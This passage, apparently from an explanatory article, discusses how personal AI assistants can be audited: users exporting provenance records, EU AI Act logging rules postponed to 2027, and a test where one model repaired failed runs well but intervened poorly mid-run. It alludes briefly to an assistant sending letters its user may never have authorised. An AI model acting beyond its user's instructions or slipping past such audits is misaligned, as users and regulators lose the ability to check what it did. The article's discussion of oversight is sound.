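A user can check her own assistant if it lets her export the provenance records. She is the best judge of whether she gave an instruction, but she will never see 3,000 letters to managers. She also can't give an outsider permission to read what her sister wrote, so other people's names and messages should be removed or replaced before she shares her records.

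Regulators could demand access to an assistant's logs, but according to Mahale, the EU has postponed their right to see the logs of many high-risk systems, along with the AI Act's logging rules for those systems, until 2 December 2027. Providers will then have to keep the logs for at least six months, but for most kinds of system the Act doesn't say what a log must contain. An assistant that arranges lunches probably won't count as high-risk, so these rules wouldn't cover it.

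AI models could do much of the reading, but a model that is good at finding mistakes afterwards may not be good at preventing them. In Canale and Soulis's test, GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing failed tasks when it could see the whole run, but it was the weakest of five models at stepping in during a run. A company with a good AI auditor would still have to test it separately before letting it approve actions in the user's place.
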